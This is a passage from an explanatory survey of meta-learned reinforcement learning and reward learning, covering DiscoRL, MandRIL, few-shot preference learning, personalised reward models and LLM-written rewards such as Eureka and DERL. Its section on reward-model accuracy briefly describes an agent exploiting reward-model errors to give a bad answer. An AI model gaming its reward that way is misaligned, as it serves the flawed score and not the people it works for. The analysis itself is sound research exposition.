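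| TPUv3 cores (Google's AI chips) | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Hours | 64 | 60 |
| Core-hours | 65,536 | 122,880 |

The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion steps in all. That is about three ordinary experiments per game, according to Oh, Kemaev and colleagues. The comparison understates the computation, because an ordinary experiment doesn't have to differentiate through its own updates, and it leaves out the work of building the system. People designed the agent's outputs, the fixed targets for $q$ and $p$, the distance $D$ and the method of meta-training. The claim that a machine discovered the rule depends partly on how much each of these choices contributes, because $q$ by itself already gives the agent a conventional value estimate.

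### What the predictions track

The researchers compared the open-ended predictions with what happened next in the games. The predictions often spiked shortly before an important event, such as a large reward. They also contained information about future policy entropy. The predictions responded to different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimate did.

A signal that rises before a large reward could be little more than a value function. The link with future entropy is stronger evidence of something new, because an ordinary value function does not predict how randomly the agent will behave. Predicting this may help with learning, because when the agent is about to act at random, a low return is weaker evidence of how good its present situation is.

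Still, these findings only partly explain the 600 numbers, and nobody has fully explained what the rule does with them. Luo points out that the findings also concern Disco57, whereas DeepMind released the Disco103 network. The published analysis therefore doesn't establish that the released rule uses the same predictions.

### Outside tests of the released rule

DeepMind released the code and Disco103's weights, so other researchers can train agents with the rule without repeating its discovery. So far, tests by other groups have appeared only in preprints and use much smaller tasks than those in the *Nature* paper.

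Luo examined the memory that Disco103 carries through an agent's lifetime. One test multiplied every reward by the same positive number in Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but many algorithms fail when rewards are very small or very large. Disco103 learned well with every multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, the rule worked only with multipliers of 1 and above.

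The memory seems to provide much of its benefit early in training. In a larger version of Catch, normal agents scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Agents scored 0.95 when Luo froze their memory after 400 updates, and 0.79 when it was held at zero. On a simplified version of Breakout, though, holding the memory at zero did not reduce the range of reward sizes that worked, so the memory's importance depends on the task.

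Another test reversed the agent's controls halfway through training. Disco103 recovered far better than DQN, a well-known version of Q-learning with a neural network, but its advantage came from how long each algorithm kept old data. Both relearn from stored experience, and DQN's much larger store held far more experience from before the switch. Luo measured recovery by the area under the learning curve. Disco103 led by 0.52 with the original stores, but it trailed by 0.09 when both stores were the same size and by 0.32 when Luo emptied DQN's store at the switch.

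Disco103 also showed no clear advantage in exploration. In DeepSea, where an agent must make a long series of correct moves to reach a reward, it solved 12 of 15 runs at a depth of 12, while DQN and A2C each solved 11. None of them was reliable at greater depths.

Luo also ran the full Atari version of Pong, and all 30 runs stayed near the lowest possible score. After one million steps, the first layer of the agent's network was inactive for all 18 test images. This suggests a problem with the network or its training settings, so the failure is poor evidence about the rule, though it does show that a frozen rule still needs a suitable agent and careful settings.

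Disco103 was developed in environments with a single learner. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used it to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. In a small kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, scored 18.5 with their usual partner but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and got in their way less often than MAPPO's agents did.

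The same experiments showed that a team's score can rise even as one agent gets worse, because its partner is also learning. In a short navigation task, the return of a team with a Disco103 agent rose by 1.07 over training. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, the return was 0.12 lower than before training.

### Discovery with random games

Gaspard repeated the discovery procedure on a small budget and changed the training environments completely. Sixteen random neural networks took the place of human-designed games. In each one, the state is a list of 32 numbers, the agent has four actions, and an episode lasts 128 steps. The reward is

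$$r_t = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t \ne \pi_{\text{anchor}}(s_t)\} + \tfrac12 f(s_{t+1}).$$

The first term subtracts half a point whenever the agent's action differs from that of a random strategy, $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$. The second adds half of $f$, a random score between −1 and 1 for the next state. Many random games would be useless for training the rule, so Gaspard kept only those in which a variant of DQN could learn to beat simple action patterns.

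Discovery used about 225 million steps in total, roughly 150 times fewer than Disco57 needed to reach its best Atari rule. Fresh agents did better with the resulting rule than with an untrained meta-network on all 26 games in the evaluation. These included the sixteen training games, four further random games and six that people had designed. On the four new random games, the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN on average. It did much less well on the human-designed games. The table gives average scores for five agents after 4 million steps:

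| Game | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The averages combine runs with very different scores. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents that used Gaspard's rule scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, but the other two scored 19 and 34. The discovery procedure was also run only once, so we can't tell how often it would produce a rule this good.

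The random games give a dense reward at every step and always last the same number of steps. In Acrobot, the agent must build up momentum before it can reach the goal, and it loses a point per step until then. Agents trained with Gaspard's rule almost never reached the goal in the first 500,000 steps, but four of the five had learned to reach it by 4 million. The random games may have provided too little training with delayed rewards, but the small discovery budget could also be the reason.

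Disco103 scored surprisingly low, given that Atari games had been part of its discovery. It lost to DQN on four of the six games and barely beat the untrained rule on Breakout. But the conditions were very different from DeepMind's. Agents read the console's memory instead of the screen, used small networks and trained for 4 million steps, compared with up to 200 million during discovery. DQN also picked its best action during testing, while the other agents drew theirs at random from the policy. The results don't contradict the *Nature* paper, but they suggest Disco103 isn't a ready replacement for standard algorithms in small experiments.

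### Other ways to search for an update rule

DiscoRL's outer loop needs gradients through the agent's learning, but other outer loops evolve a network or have a language model write code. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared such methods. They compared them on performance, interpretability and resource use, for learned components in different parts of reinforcement learning. Performance alone favours large learned networks like DiscoRL's. DiscoRL does poorly on the other two criteria, because its discovery takes over 65,000 core-hours and produces a network that nobody can read as a formula.

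Researchers can sometimes work out what a learned network does. In Discovered Policy Optimisation, a 2022 method that Luo mentions, they learned one component of a policy update, analysed it and wrote a formula that did a similar job. Doing the same for DiscoRL's meta-network would be much harder, because it has two recurrent memories and sets hundreds of targets at once, while the earlier component had a narrow role and no memory.

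Language models can produce a readable rule from the start. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) defines a candidate rule as an executable training procedure built around a differentiable loss, $L_f(\theta, \xi; \mathcal{D})$, where $\theta$ are the policy's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is the agent's experience, and $\xi$ covers any extra parts the rule introduces, such as another network. The policy's architecture, the optimiser and the training loop stay fixed, so the search focuses on the rule.

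In such a search, the agent still learns from the extrinsic reward, and the outer loop still ranks candidates by the return. The outer loop doesn't have to differentiate through training, so it can wait until an agent has finished learning before it scores a rule. But it needs a training run to test each candidate, as the searches over reward functions did. A language model's training data also describes many existing algorithms, which probably makes its first candidates far better than a random meta-network but may keep the search close to published ideas.

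*RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports early results on robot control, which the DiscoRL paper's benchmarks mostly do not test. It used language models to evolve variants of SAC, a standard actor–critic algorithm for continuous actions, and the median improvement over its own SAC baseline was 39.8% across 17 tasks. The return rose from 302 to 647 on a running task for a simulated cheetah, but by only 1.4% on Ant, far less than the variation between runs. The largest relative gain was on a task where a robot arm pushes an object, with the average return rising from 5 to 1,825. The standard deviation there was 1,875, so some runs probably learned the task while others still failed.

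## Learning a new person's or task's reward from a few examples

DiscoRL needs a written extrinsic reward for every training game. A reward model instead learns from human demonstrations or choices, but one person will give only a few. An outer loop can help by learning from many earlier tasks or people.

The designer chooses the human data and the range of tasks or people. The outer loop usually learns a starting point from which a reward model adapts quickly. A new agent needs no extrinsic reward, but it does need a few examples for each new task or person. In most of the experiments below, a program that had access to the true reward replaced the human.

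### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. Suppose an expert in the five-cell corridor walks straight out to the right. This behavior is consistent with a reward of 1 at the right-hand exit, a reward of 5 there, or a reward of 1 there plus a bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right. Adding a potential-based shaping reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, so no number of demonstrations of that policy can rule it out.

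Some of this ambiguity matters only when the robot moves to another corridor. If a green sign hangs over the right-hand exit, the expert may have been heading for the sign or for the right-hand end. The two rewards would send the robot to the same end of this corridor, but to opposite ends of one where the sign hangs on the left.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, assumes that the expert takes a trip $\tau$ with probability

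$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(R(\tau)),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the trip's return and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expert may make mistakes, but costly ones are rare. The method looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, under which an expert would go left as often as right.

In the corridor with one cell and two exits, if the learned rewards for both exits start at 0, the model predicts a 50% chance that the expert goes right. If the expert goes right in the demonstration, the slope of the loss with respect to each exit's reward is the expected number of visits minus the demonstrated number, which is −0.5 for the right exit and 0.5 for the left. A gradient descent step of size 1 changes the rewards to 0.5 for the right exit and −0.5 for the left, and the predicted chance of going right rises to 73%. Rewards of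 1.5 and 0.5 would fit equally well, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards.

### MandRIL: adapting a reward to demonstrations

The ambiguity gets worse when the reward model is a neural network that reads images. Given a few demonstrations, the network can simply memorise where the expert went, and its rewards are of no use once the objects move. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations of other tasks to narrow the choice. Their method, MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning), applies MAML to the reward network. It looks for starting weights $\theta$ that solve

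$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i^{\text{test}}\!\left(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\right).$$

Each loss is the negative log-probability of some demonstrations of task $i$ under the maximum-entropy model. The training and test losses use different demonstrations of the same task, so a network that memorised the training demonstrations would do badly on the test loss.

Each inner step takes a lot of computation because the program has to find the best policy for the current reward, count how often that policy visits each state, and compare the counts with the expert's. The outer loop then differentiates through this calculation. This is possible only because the program has a model of how each action changes the world, which a robot in a real house usually lacks.

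The starting weights $\theta$ act as a prior belief about what experts tend to want, because a few gradient steps can reach only nearby reward functions. For simple models, this is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on $\theta$. For deep networks, Xu and colleagues call the correspondence a coarse approximation. They trained with one or a few inner steps, but performance on new tasks in their first test environment kept improving for up to 20 steps.

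In that world, SpriteWorld, the agent sees a picture of a landscape with three objects from the video game StarCraft, one of which is the goal and two of which are obstacles. The true reward, hidden from the learner, is −8 for hitting an obstacle, −2 for crossing grass and −1 for crossing dirt. Xu and colleagues meta-trained on 1,000 such tasks. For each of 32 test tasks, the program received demonstrations in one landscape and had to produce a reward that worked in another, with the same objects in new places. The researchers measured how much worse the best policy under the learned reward did than the best policy under the true one.

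With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL clearly outperformed the alternatives, including on tasks with objects that had never appeared in training. The alternatives fitted the first landscape but failed in the second. With 20 or more demonstrations, a reward network trained from random weights did as well as MandRIL. Training one network on all the earlier tasks at once and then fine-tuning it worked worse than starting from random weights, probably because an object that is the goal in one task is an obstacle in another.

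The other test took place in simulated houses, where the agent had either to reach an object or place, or to pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The images already labelled each kind of object. All methods received five demonstrations per task, and the table gives success rates in percent:

| Method | Known houses, carry | Known houses, reach | New houses, carry | New houses, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
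| Copying the expert's actions | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Reward pre-trained on all tasks at once | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Reward from random weights | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

Meta-learning added eight to ten percentage points on the harder tasks and one to three on the easier ones. Starting from random weights works fairly well here because the network gets over 2,000 images of each house on average, even with five demonstrations. The paper's combined rates for MandRIL, 77.3% and 82.6%, look too high. Weighting its separate rates by the task mix that the other methods' totals imply gives about 72% and 80%.

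### Learning from choices instead of demonstrations

People can often judge a task they can't perform. A viewer may not be able to steer a robot arm but can usually tell which of two clips shows it closer to the door handle. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a reward. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total learned rewards in clips A and B, the predicted probability that the viewer prefers A is

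$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two trips to choose from. The loss is $-\log P$ of the clip that the viewer preferred. If both clips have the same total reward, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred clip's total is higher by 2, the prediction is 88% and the loss is 0.13. Training raises the reward for whatever the preferred clips have in common. Again, the prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so an ordinary reward network needs a great many answers.

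### Teaching a robot with a hundred answers

PEBBLE, a 2021 method, learns each task from scratch. For some tasks in Meta-World, the benchmark with the simulated robot arm, it needed up to 50,000 comparisons, more than any person would answer. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) pre-trained the reward network with MAML on comparisons from ten other tasks, such as opening a window, using the Bradley–Terry loss in both loops.

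On a new task, the agent acts for several thousand steps and learns by SAC from the rewards that the network assigns. The program then picks pairs of short clips on which three copies of the reward network disagree, and the person says which clip in each pair is better. After each round of answers, the program resets the network to its pre-trained weights and adapts it to all the answers so far, and the agent resumes training. When Hejna and Sadigh let the network continue training without the reset, it did worse, although it usually still beat PEBBLE.

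With one twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budget of comparisons, Hejna and Sadigh's method matched an agent trained on the true reward in five of six new tasks, all except Button Press. It used between 200 comparisons, for closing a window or door, and 2,500, for Sweep Into. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few. On three tasks, halving the number of comparisons reduced the method's performance only slightly. The method also learned to run at a set speed from about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE was still far behind after 1,000.

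A program gave all these answers by comparing true rewards. Pre-training used another 1.5 million such comparisons (ten tasks with 25 variations each, and 6,000 comparisons per variation), while PEBBLE used no earlier data. The twentyfold saving therefore applies only to the new task, and it requires that someone has already solved similar tasks or written rewards for them.

With real people the budgets were smaller still:

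| Task | Comparisons per policy | Time until the last answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point to a hidden goal | 36 | About 22 minutes |
| Reaching a hidden goal with a two-part arm | 48 | About 28 minutes |
| Closing a window | 64 | About 45 minutes |
| Closing a door | 100 | About 1 hour |

The times cover four policies, two per method, that one expert familiar with the benchmarks trained in parallel, so each result averages only two runs. On the window task, the new method succeeded and PEBBLE failed completely. PEBBLE made some progress on the door task, probably because an arm can close a door by slamming into it, while the pre-trained reward encouraged the agent to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh list this as a case where pre-training hindered the reward model.

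They also found that people struggled with the questions, because two clips that maximise disagreement between reward networks often look identical to a viewer. The program therefore let people skip questions and chose half of the Meta-World pairs at random. When four people trained the two-part arm, the results stayed good as long as a person's answers agreed with the true reward at least about 75% of the time.

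A final test moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm, again with artificial answers. The arm stopped about 6 cm from its target on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. When pushing a block, it missed one target by an average of 19 cm and the other by 6 cm, compared with 28 and 17 cm for PEBBLE. These errors are clearly smaller than PEBBLE's, but the averages still fall outside Hejna and Sadigh's thresholds for success, which were 2.5 cm for a reach and 5 cm for a push.

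### Checking the reward by the values it produces

An outer loop can also help without earlier tasks. Liu, Bai and colleagues (*Meta-Reward-Net*, 2022) judge a reward model partly by the value function the agent learns from it.

This value function, $Q$, learns in the inner loop. Before each outer update, the program copies $Q$ and trains the copy for one step on the reward model's current rewards. It uses the copy to predict the person's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing each clip's total reward with the copy's value at the clip's first step. If the copy predicts badly, the chain rule gives the change in the reward model that would have led to a better copy. This is LIRPG's calculation with preference labels in place of the extrinsic return. The reward model also keeps its ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which Liu and colleagues consider necessary.

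$Q$ is a loose substitute for a clip's reward. It predicts the total reward that follows the first action under the agent's current policy, whereas the viewer judged only a clip of fixed length, which an earlier policy may have produced. A good clip could therefore come before a bad stretch that the viewer never saw.

In tests on six Meta-World tasks and three simulated locomotion tasks, the method did better than PEBBLE and two other preference methods given the same number of labels, which ranged from 100 for opening a window to 10,000 for hammering a nail. On two tasks, Liu and colleagues varied the number from 100 to 2,000, and the method's lead shrank as labels increased. They don't report how many labels the other methods would have needed to match it, so the results show that it needs fewer labels but not how many fewer. A program, rather than people, provided every label by comparing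 true rewards.

The evidence for the proposed explanation is weaker. The error in $Q$ fell from 0.12 to 0.10 on one task and from 0.52 to 0.48 on another, but the standard deviation across ten runs was about as large as either change.

### Meta Reward Modeling: two numbers per person

With language models, users differ more than the task does. One user likes short answers and another wants every detail. A reward model fitted to everyone averages over their preferences, while a model fitted to one user has too few examples. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) treat each user as a separate meta-learning task, a method they call Meta Reward Modeling (MRM).

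The reward that user $i$ gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$ is a weighted sum of base reward functions:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

All users share the base functions $\phi_k$, which are small networks on top of an existing reward model's representation of the text. Only the weights $w_i$ are specific to each user. The experiments use $K = 2$, so the system stores two numbers per person.

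In the inner loop, a user's weights start from a shared $w_0$ and take one gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss, using 10% of that user's training comparisons. For a single comparison, let $\Delta\phi$ be the base rewards of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let $P$ be the predicted probability of the user's actual choice. The update is

$$w_i = w_0 + \alpha\,(1-P)\,\Delta\phi.$$

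Suppose that the first base function favours short answers and the second favours detailed ones. (Real base functions come without labels.) The shared weights are (0.5, 0.5), the step size is 1, and a new user picks the longer of two answers, with $\Delta\phi = (-1, 2)$. The reward gap before the update is $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$, so $P = 0.62$. The weights then move by $0.38 \times (-1, 2)$:

$$w_i \approx (0.12,\; 1.26), \qquad \text{new gap} \approx -0.12 + 2.51 = 2.39, \qquad P \approx 0.92.$$

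One answer has turned a mild guess into a confident one. A less surprising choice would have changed the weights less, because $1-P$ would have been smaller.

The outer loop tests the adapted weights on the other 90% of the user's comparisons and changes both $w_0$ and the base functions to lower the loss on those comparisons. It therefore learns the starting weights and which two qualities are most useful for telling people apart.

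### Extra weight on users who are hard to learn

An outer loop that minimises the average loss can neglect unusual users. Cai and colleagues therefore multiply each user's loss $L_i$ by a weight before adding them up:

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{1+e^{-(L_i-\tau)/\gamma}}\;L_i$$

The threshold $\tau$ separates the harder half of the users in a batch from the easier half, and $\gamma = 0.5$ makes the transition gradual. The main experiments use batches of only two users. If their losses are 0.9 and 0.4 and the threshold lies halfway between, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. A user therefore counts as "hard to learn" only relative to one other user, and the easier user still contributes to training. Concentrating on the hardest tenth of larger batches lowered overall accuracy and didn't even help the worst-served users.

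A user's loss can also be high because they have unusual tastes, which the model should learn, or because they answered carelessly, which leaves little to learn. The formula gives more weight to both kinds of user.

### How accurate it is

Cai and colleagues used two datasets of human choices. PRISM contains conversations with language models, and after filtering it had 1,287 users with about six conversations each. Reddit TLDR contains choices between two summaries of a post, with 40 users and about 3,750 choices each. To imitate scarce feedback, they kept only 100 or 150 choices from each training user. They left half the users out of meta-training. At test time, the model received a few choices from each of these new users, 50 in the Reddit data, and predicted the rest.

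The comparison includes a single Bradley–Terry model for everyone and several personalised methods. GPO and VPL feed a user's earlier choices into a shared network. PAL and LoRe learn separate weights for each user without meta-learning. SynthesizeMe writes a description of the user and gives it to a language model that judges the answers. The table shows the accuracy for new users in percent, averaged over 20 random splits:

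| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 choices | Reddit, 150 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model (Skywork V1) | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| One Bradley–Terry model for all | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| MRM on Skywork V1 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
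| MRM on Skywork V2 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

MRM scores highest in every column, but by small margins. Most of the other methods use representations from Skywork V1, so the fair comparison is with MRM's V1 row, which beats the best other method by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The paper marks only the V2 results as statistically significant, and those also benefit from a better underlying reward model. The V1 version gets about seven more choices right per thousand on PRISM than one model for everyone, and 12 or 13 more on Reddit.

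When Cai and colleagues trained each user's weights separately, without meta-learning, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below that of a single model shared by all users. This supports their main claim that personal weights reduce accuracy when they have to be learned from scratch on so little data. Removing the extra emphasis on hard-to-learn users lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and replacing the weighted sum with one network that adapts as a whole lowered it by 1.1 points.

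For the tenth of new PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, MRM averaged 37.9%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing but still better than its rivals on this measure. The figure is low partly by chance, because each user's test set comes from about three conversations, and selecting the lowest scores afterwards also selects users whose scores were low by bad luck.

Using two base functions instead of one helped only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. With one function, a positive weight can change the model's confidence but not which answer it ranks higher, so nearly every user gets the same ranking. With two, rankings depend only on the ratio of the weights and their signs, which still leaves little room for individual taste. Much of MRM's lead may therefore come from better training of the shared part rather than from capturing differences in taste.

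### FSPO: adapting the answers directly

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), short for few-shot preference optimization, personalizes a language model's answers without first building a personal reward model. The language model takes a few of the user's earlier choices as input along with the new question, and its answer reflects them. (Anikait Singh, the first author, is not the Singh who searched for rewards in the boxes world.)

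The outer loop trains the model on many users. For each one, it shows the model some choices and trains it to favour the preferred answer in a further pair. No separate reward model exists, but the model's own probabilities imply one:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ includes the user's earlier choices, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before training. The implied reward is high for an answer that training has made more probable. FSPO doesn't change the weights for a new user, so it resembles RL², with the prompt text replacing the recurrent memory. MRM changes two weights per user and produces a reward that any agent could train on, whereas FSPO produces answers immediately but nothing that an experimenter could move to a different model.

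Real choices sorted by user are scarce, so Singh and colleagues had language models invent over a million choices. For the broadest of their three tests, they created 1,500 fictional people based on age, region and gender. Early versions were too vague to give consistent answers, preferring vegan cakes in one pair and steakhouses in another, so a language model added details until the choices became predictable. The trained model can also write a description of the user from the examples before answering, and then use that description to answer.

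A language model judged the answers for fictional users that the trained model had not seen. The table shows how often each method's answer beat that of the untrained base model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct:

| Method | Wins against the base model (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model with examples in the prompt | 63.2 |
| Ordinary preference training, same for all users | 72.4 |
| FSPO | 82.6 |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3 |
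| Base model given the true description | 90.9 |

Ordinary preference training accounts for a large share of the improvement, and adapting to the user adds about ten points. Using the written description adds nearly eight more, and the result is almost as good as with the true description.

In a study with 50 real people, FSPO's answers won 68% of comparisons with the base model and 72% with a model trained to imitate preferred answers. This is direct evidence that people like the results, and Cai and colleagues offer none. But the study can't show how much people valued the personalization, because it left out the model with ordinary preference training, which had won 72% against the base model in the artificial test.

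### What a few examples cannot settle

Suppose again that the user picks the longer answer, with $\Delta\phi = (-1, 2)$. Weights of (1, 1) describe someone who likes both brevity and detail, and weights of (−1, 0) describe someone who dislikes brevity and doesn't care about detail. Both give a reward gap of 1 and predict the choice with 73% probability. If the next two answers differ only in brevity, the first set of weights gives the shorter one a 73% chance of being picked, and the second gives it 27%. Only another question can show which set fits the user better, and until the user answers one, the prediction depends on the starting weights.

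Singh and colleagues note that a user can answer $N$ choices between two answers in at most $2^N$ ways, so eight choices distinguish at most 256 kinds of people. Telling 1,500 fictional people apart would take at least 11 choices, even if each one split the remaining candidates evenly. The outer loop learns only from earlier people, so it can't supply the missing information about a particular new person. If those earlier people were fictional and built from age, region and gender, its predictions may be stereotypes. Hejna and Sadigh similarly expect that for a robot task very unlike the earlier ones, training the reward from scratch would work better than adapting it.

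Better questions would help, but those that best distinguish two reward models are often the hardest for people to answer. People also contradict themselves, and their tastes change, whereas MRM assumes fixed tastes.

### Does better prediction lead to better behaviour?

For the simulated tasks, there is good evidence that an adapted reward leads to better behaviour. Xu and colleagues computed the best policy for each learned reward and checked it against the true reward. Hejna and Sadigh trained agents from start to finish on the learned reward, as did Liu and colleagues. All three groups had a true reward to measure success by.

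There is no such evidence for MRM. Cai and colleagues did not train a language model on their reward, and they acknowledge that accuracy in predicting choices doesn't directly measure the quality of the answers that training would produce. FSPO's human study doesn't provide this evidence either, because it tested answers produced without a separate reward model.

A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily train a better agent, because accuracy counts correctly ranked pairs, while an agent in training looks for the highest reward it can find. If a reward model ranks ten answers correctly except that it puts the worst one first, it gets 36 of the 45 pairs right, or 80%, but an agent that maximises its reward gives the worst answer. A model that puts the best answer first and the other nine in reverse order gets nine pairs right, or 20%, but leads the agent to give the best answer. Real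 reward models rarely make errors in such simple patterns, but a lead of half a percentage point in accuracy is weak evidence of which model puts a bad answer first. Training also leads the agent to write answers unlike those in the test set, where it may exploit errors that the accuracy score didn't measure.

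## Reward functions written and revised by language models

A reward model such as MRM's is a neural network, so people cannot tell what it rewards by reading it. A reward function can also be a short, readable program written by a language model. In the methods below, a language model proposes several reward programs, a separate agent trains on each one, and the method chooses which programs to keep based on the trained agents' scores. The language model then writes new versions.

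This search has the same structure as the one Singh and colleagues ran on the boxes world, with the score in place of fitness. But a program can combine any quantities in the simulator in any formula, so nobody could list all the candidates in advance. The language model suggests plausible ones instead, as in the searches for update rules.

### Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward function removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in Python, and *Eureka* trained an agent on each with PPO. It scored the agents by a measure of success that the designer had fixed for the task, such as whether two robot hands had completed a handover. It then sent GPT-4 the best reward function, with a record of how the value of each of its terms had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 revised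 versions. Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, for a total of 400 training runs per task. After a search, a new agent can train on the final reward function without the designer's measure.

Recording each term of the reward separately helps because a score alone doesn't show why a reward failed. When Ma and colleagues left out this record, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. Revising rewards also worked better than generating more first attempts, as two rounds of 16 candidates scored higher than a single batch of 32.

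One of their examples is a reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target position. In the first draft, the reward went up as the fingertips moved away from the object. The revised version has a distance term that goes up as they get closer, and a new penalty for spinning the object too fast. If $\omega$ is the speed of rotation, the penalty is

$$0.2\,e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)} \quad \text{when } \omega > 0.5, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

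The penalty is 0.2 just above the threshold but only 0.016 at a speed of 1, so it shrinks as the object spins faster, which is presumably a mistake. A person can find it by reading the code, which would be much harder if the reward function were a neural network. But the search doesn't check whether a term makes sense, and it will keep a faulty one if the agent scores well.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks involving ten kinds of simulated robot. They report that its rewards outperformed those written by the benchmarks' designers on 83% of the tasks. In their breakdown, Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine tasks in one set and on 15 of 20 in the other. Those 24 tasks are also 83% of the total, so the reported figure seems to include ties.

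The comparison between Eureka's rewards and the human-written ones was unfair in both directions. The PPO settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, but Eureka's rewards had been selected on the same measure used in the comparison. GPT-4 had probably not seen the human-written rewards, because both benchmarks were released around or after its training data cutoff. It is less certain that newer models have not seen them.

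Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, reran Eureka with Qwen3-Max, a newer language model. Eureka's rewards did better than human-written ones on four of six tasks and worse on the other two. They attribute some of Eureka's instability to the way each round starts from the best reward of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Their own method keeps the five best rewards so far and gives the language model three jobs: trying something new, making small repairs, and combining two good rewards.

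On a scale where human-written rewards score 1, the new method averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46. Excluding a single task, opening a cabinet, lowers these averages to 1.36 and 1.13.

### DERL trains the model that writes the rewards

GPT-4's weights stay the same throughout a Eureka search, so it can learn from earlier attempts only through the text in its prompt. In *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Cheng, Li and colleagues introduce DERL, a method that instead trains the reward-writing language model, called the proposer. The agents it writes rewards for are also language models, which solve mathematics problems or carry out tasks in simulated worlds through text.

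The proposer is very small, with half a billion parameters, and it doesn't write free-form code. It can use only numbers, parentheses, arithmetic operators and a few ready-made measurements called primitives. For mathematics there are four primitives, each equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not:

- $g_1$: the final answer is correct.
- $g_2$: the final answer is in the required box.
- $g_3$: the text contains markers such as "Step 1".
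- $g_4$: the correct answer appears somewhere in the text.

One of the formulas that DERL found is

$$R = g_1 + 0.5\,g_2 + 0.1\,(g_3 + g_4).$$

The weights determine how much correctness counts relative to formatting. Suppose one agent gives a correct answer with no box or step markers, and another gives a wrong answer with perfect formatting. A plain average of the four primitives gives both agents 0.5, while the formula above gives them 1.1 and 0.6. Rewarding formatting as much as correctness may be why simple bonuses for formatting lowered accuracy on MATH, the harder of two mathematics benchmarks, by up to 4.2 points.

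In each round, the proposer writes eight formulas. In the inner loop, eight agents train by GRPO, one on each formula, using 80% of the training data. Cheng and colleagues then test the agents on the other 20% and score each formula by its agent's success rate. A formula that fails to run scores 0. In the outer loop, the proposer also trains by GRPO, with these scores as its reward, so it becomes more likely to write formulas like those that scored above the group's average. After the last round, a fresh agent trains on the selected formula with all the training data.

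The designer fixes the measure of success and the primitives, and DERL learns how to combine them. A new agent still needs the measure of success, because it is $g_1$ in the formula.

### The empirical meta-gradient

Cheng and colleagues say that the proposer captures an "empirical meta-gradient". Write $\psi$ for the proposer's weights, $\pi_\psi(\phi)$ for the probability that it writes formula $\phi$, and $v(\phi)$ for the score of an agent trained on that formula. The gradient of the expected score is

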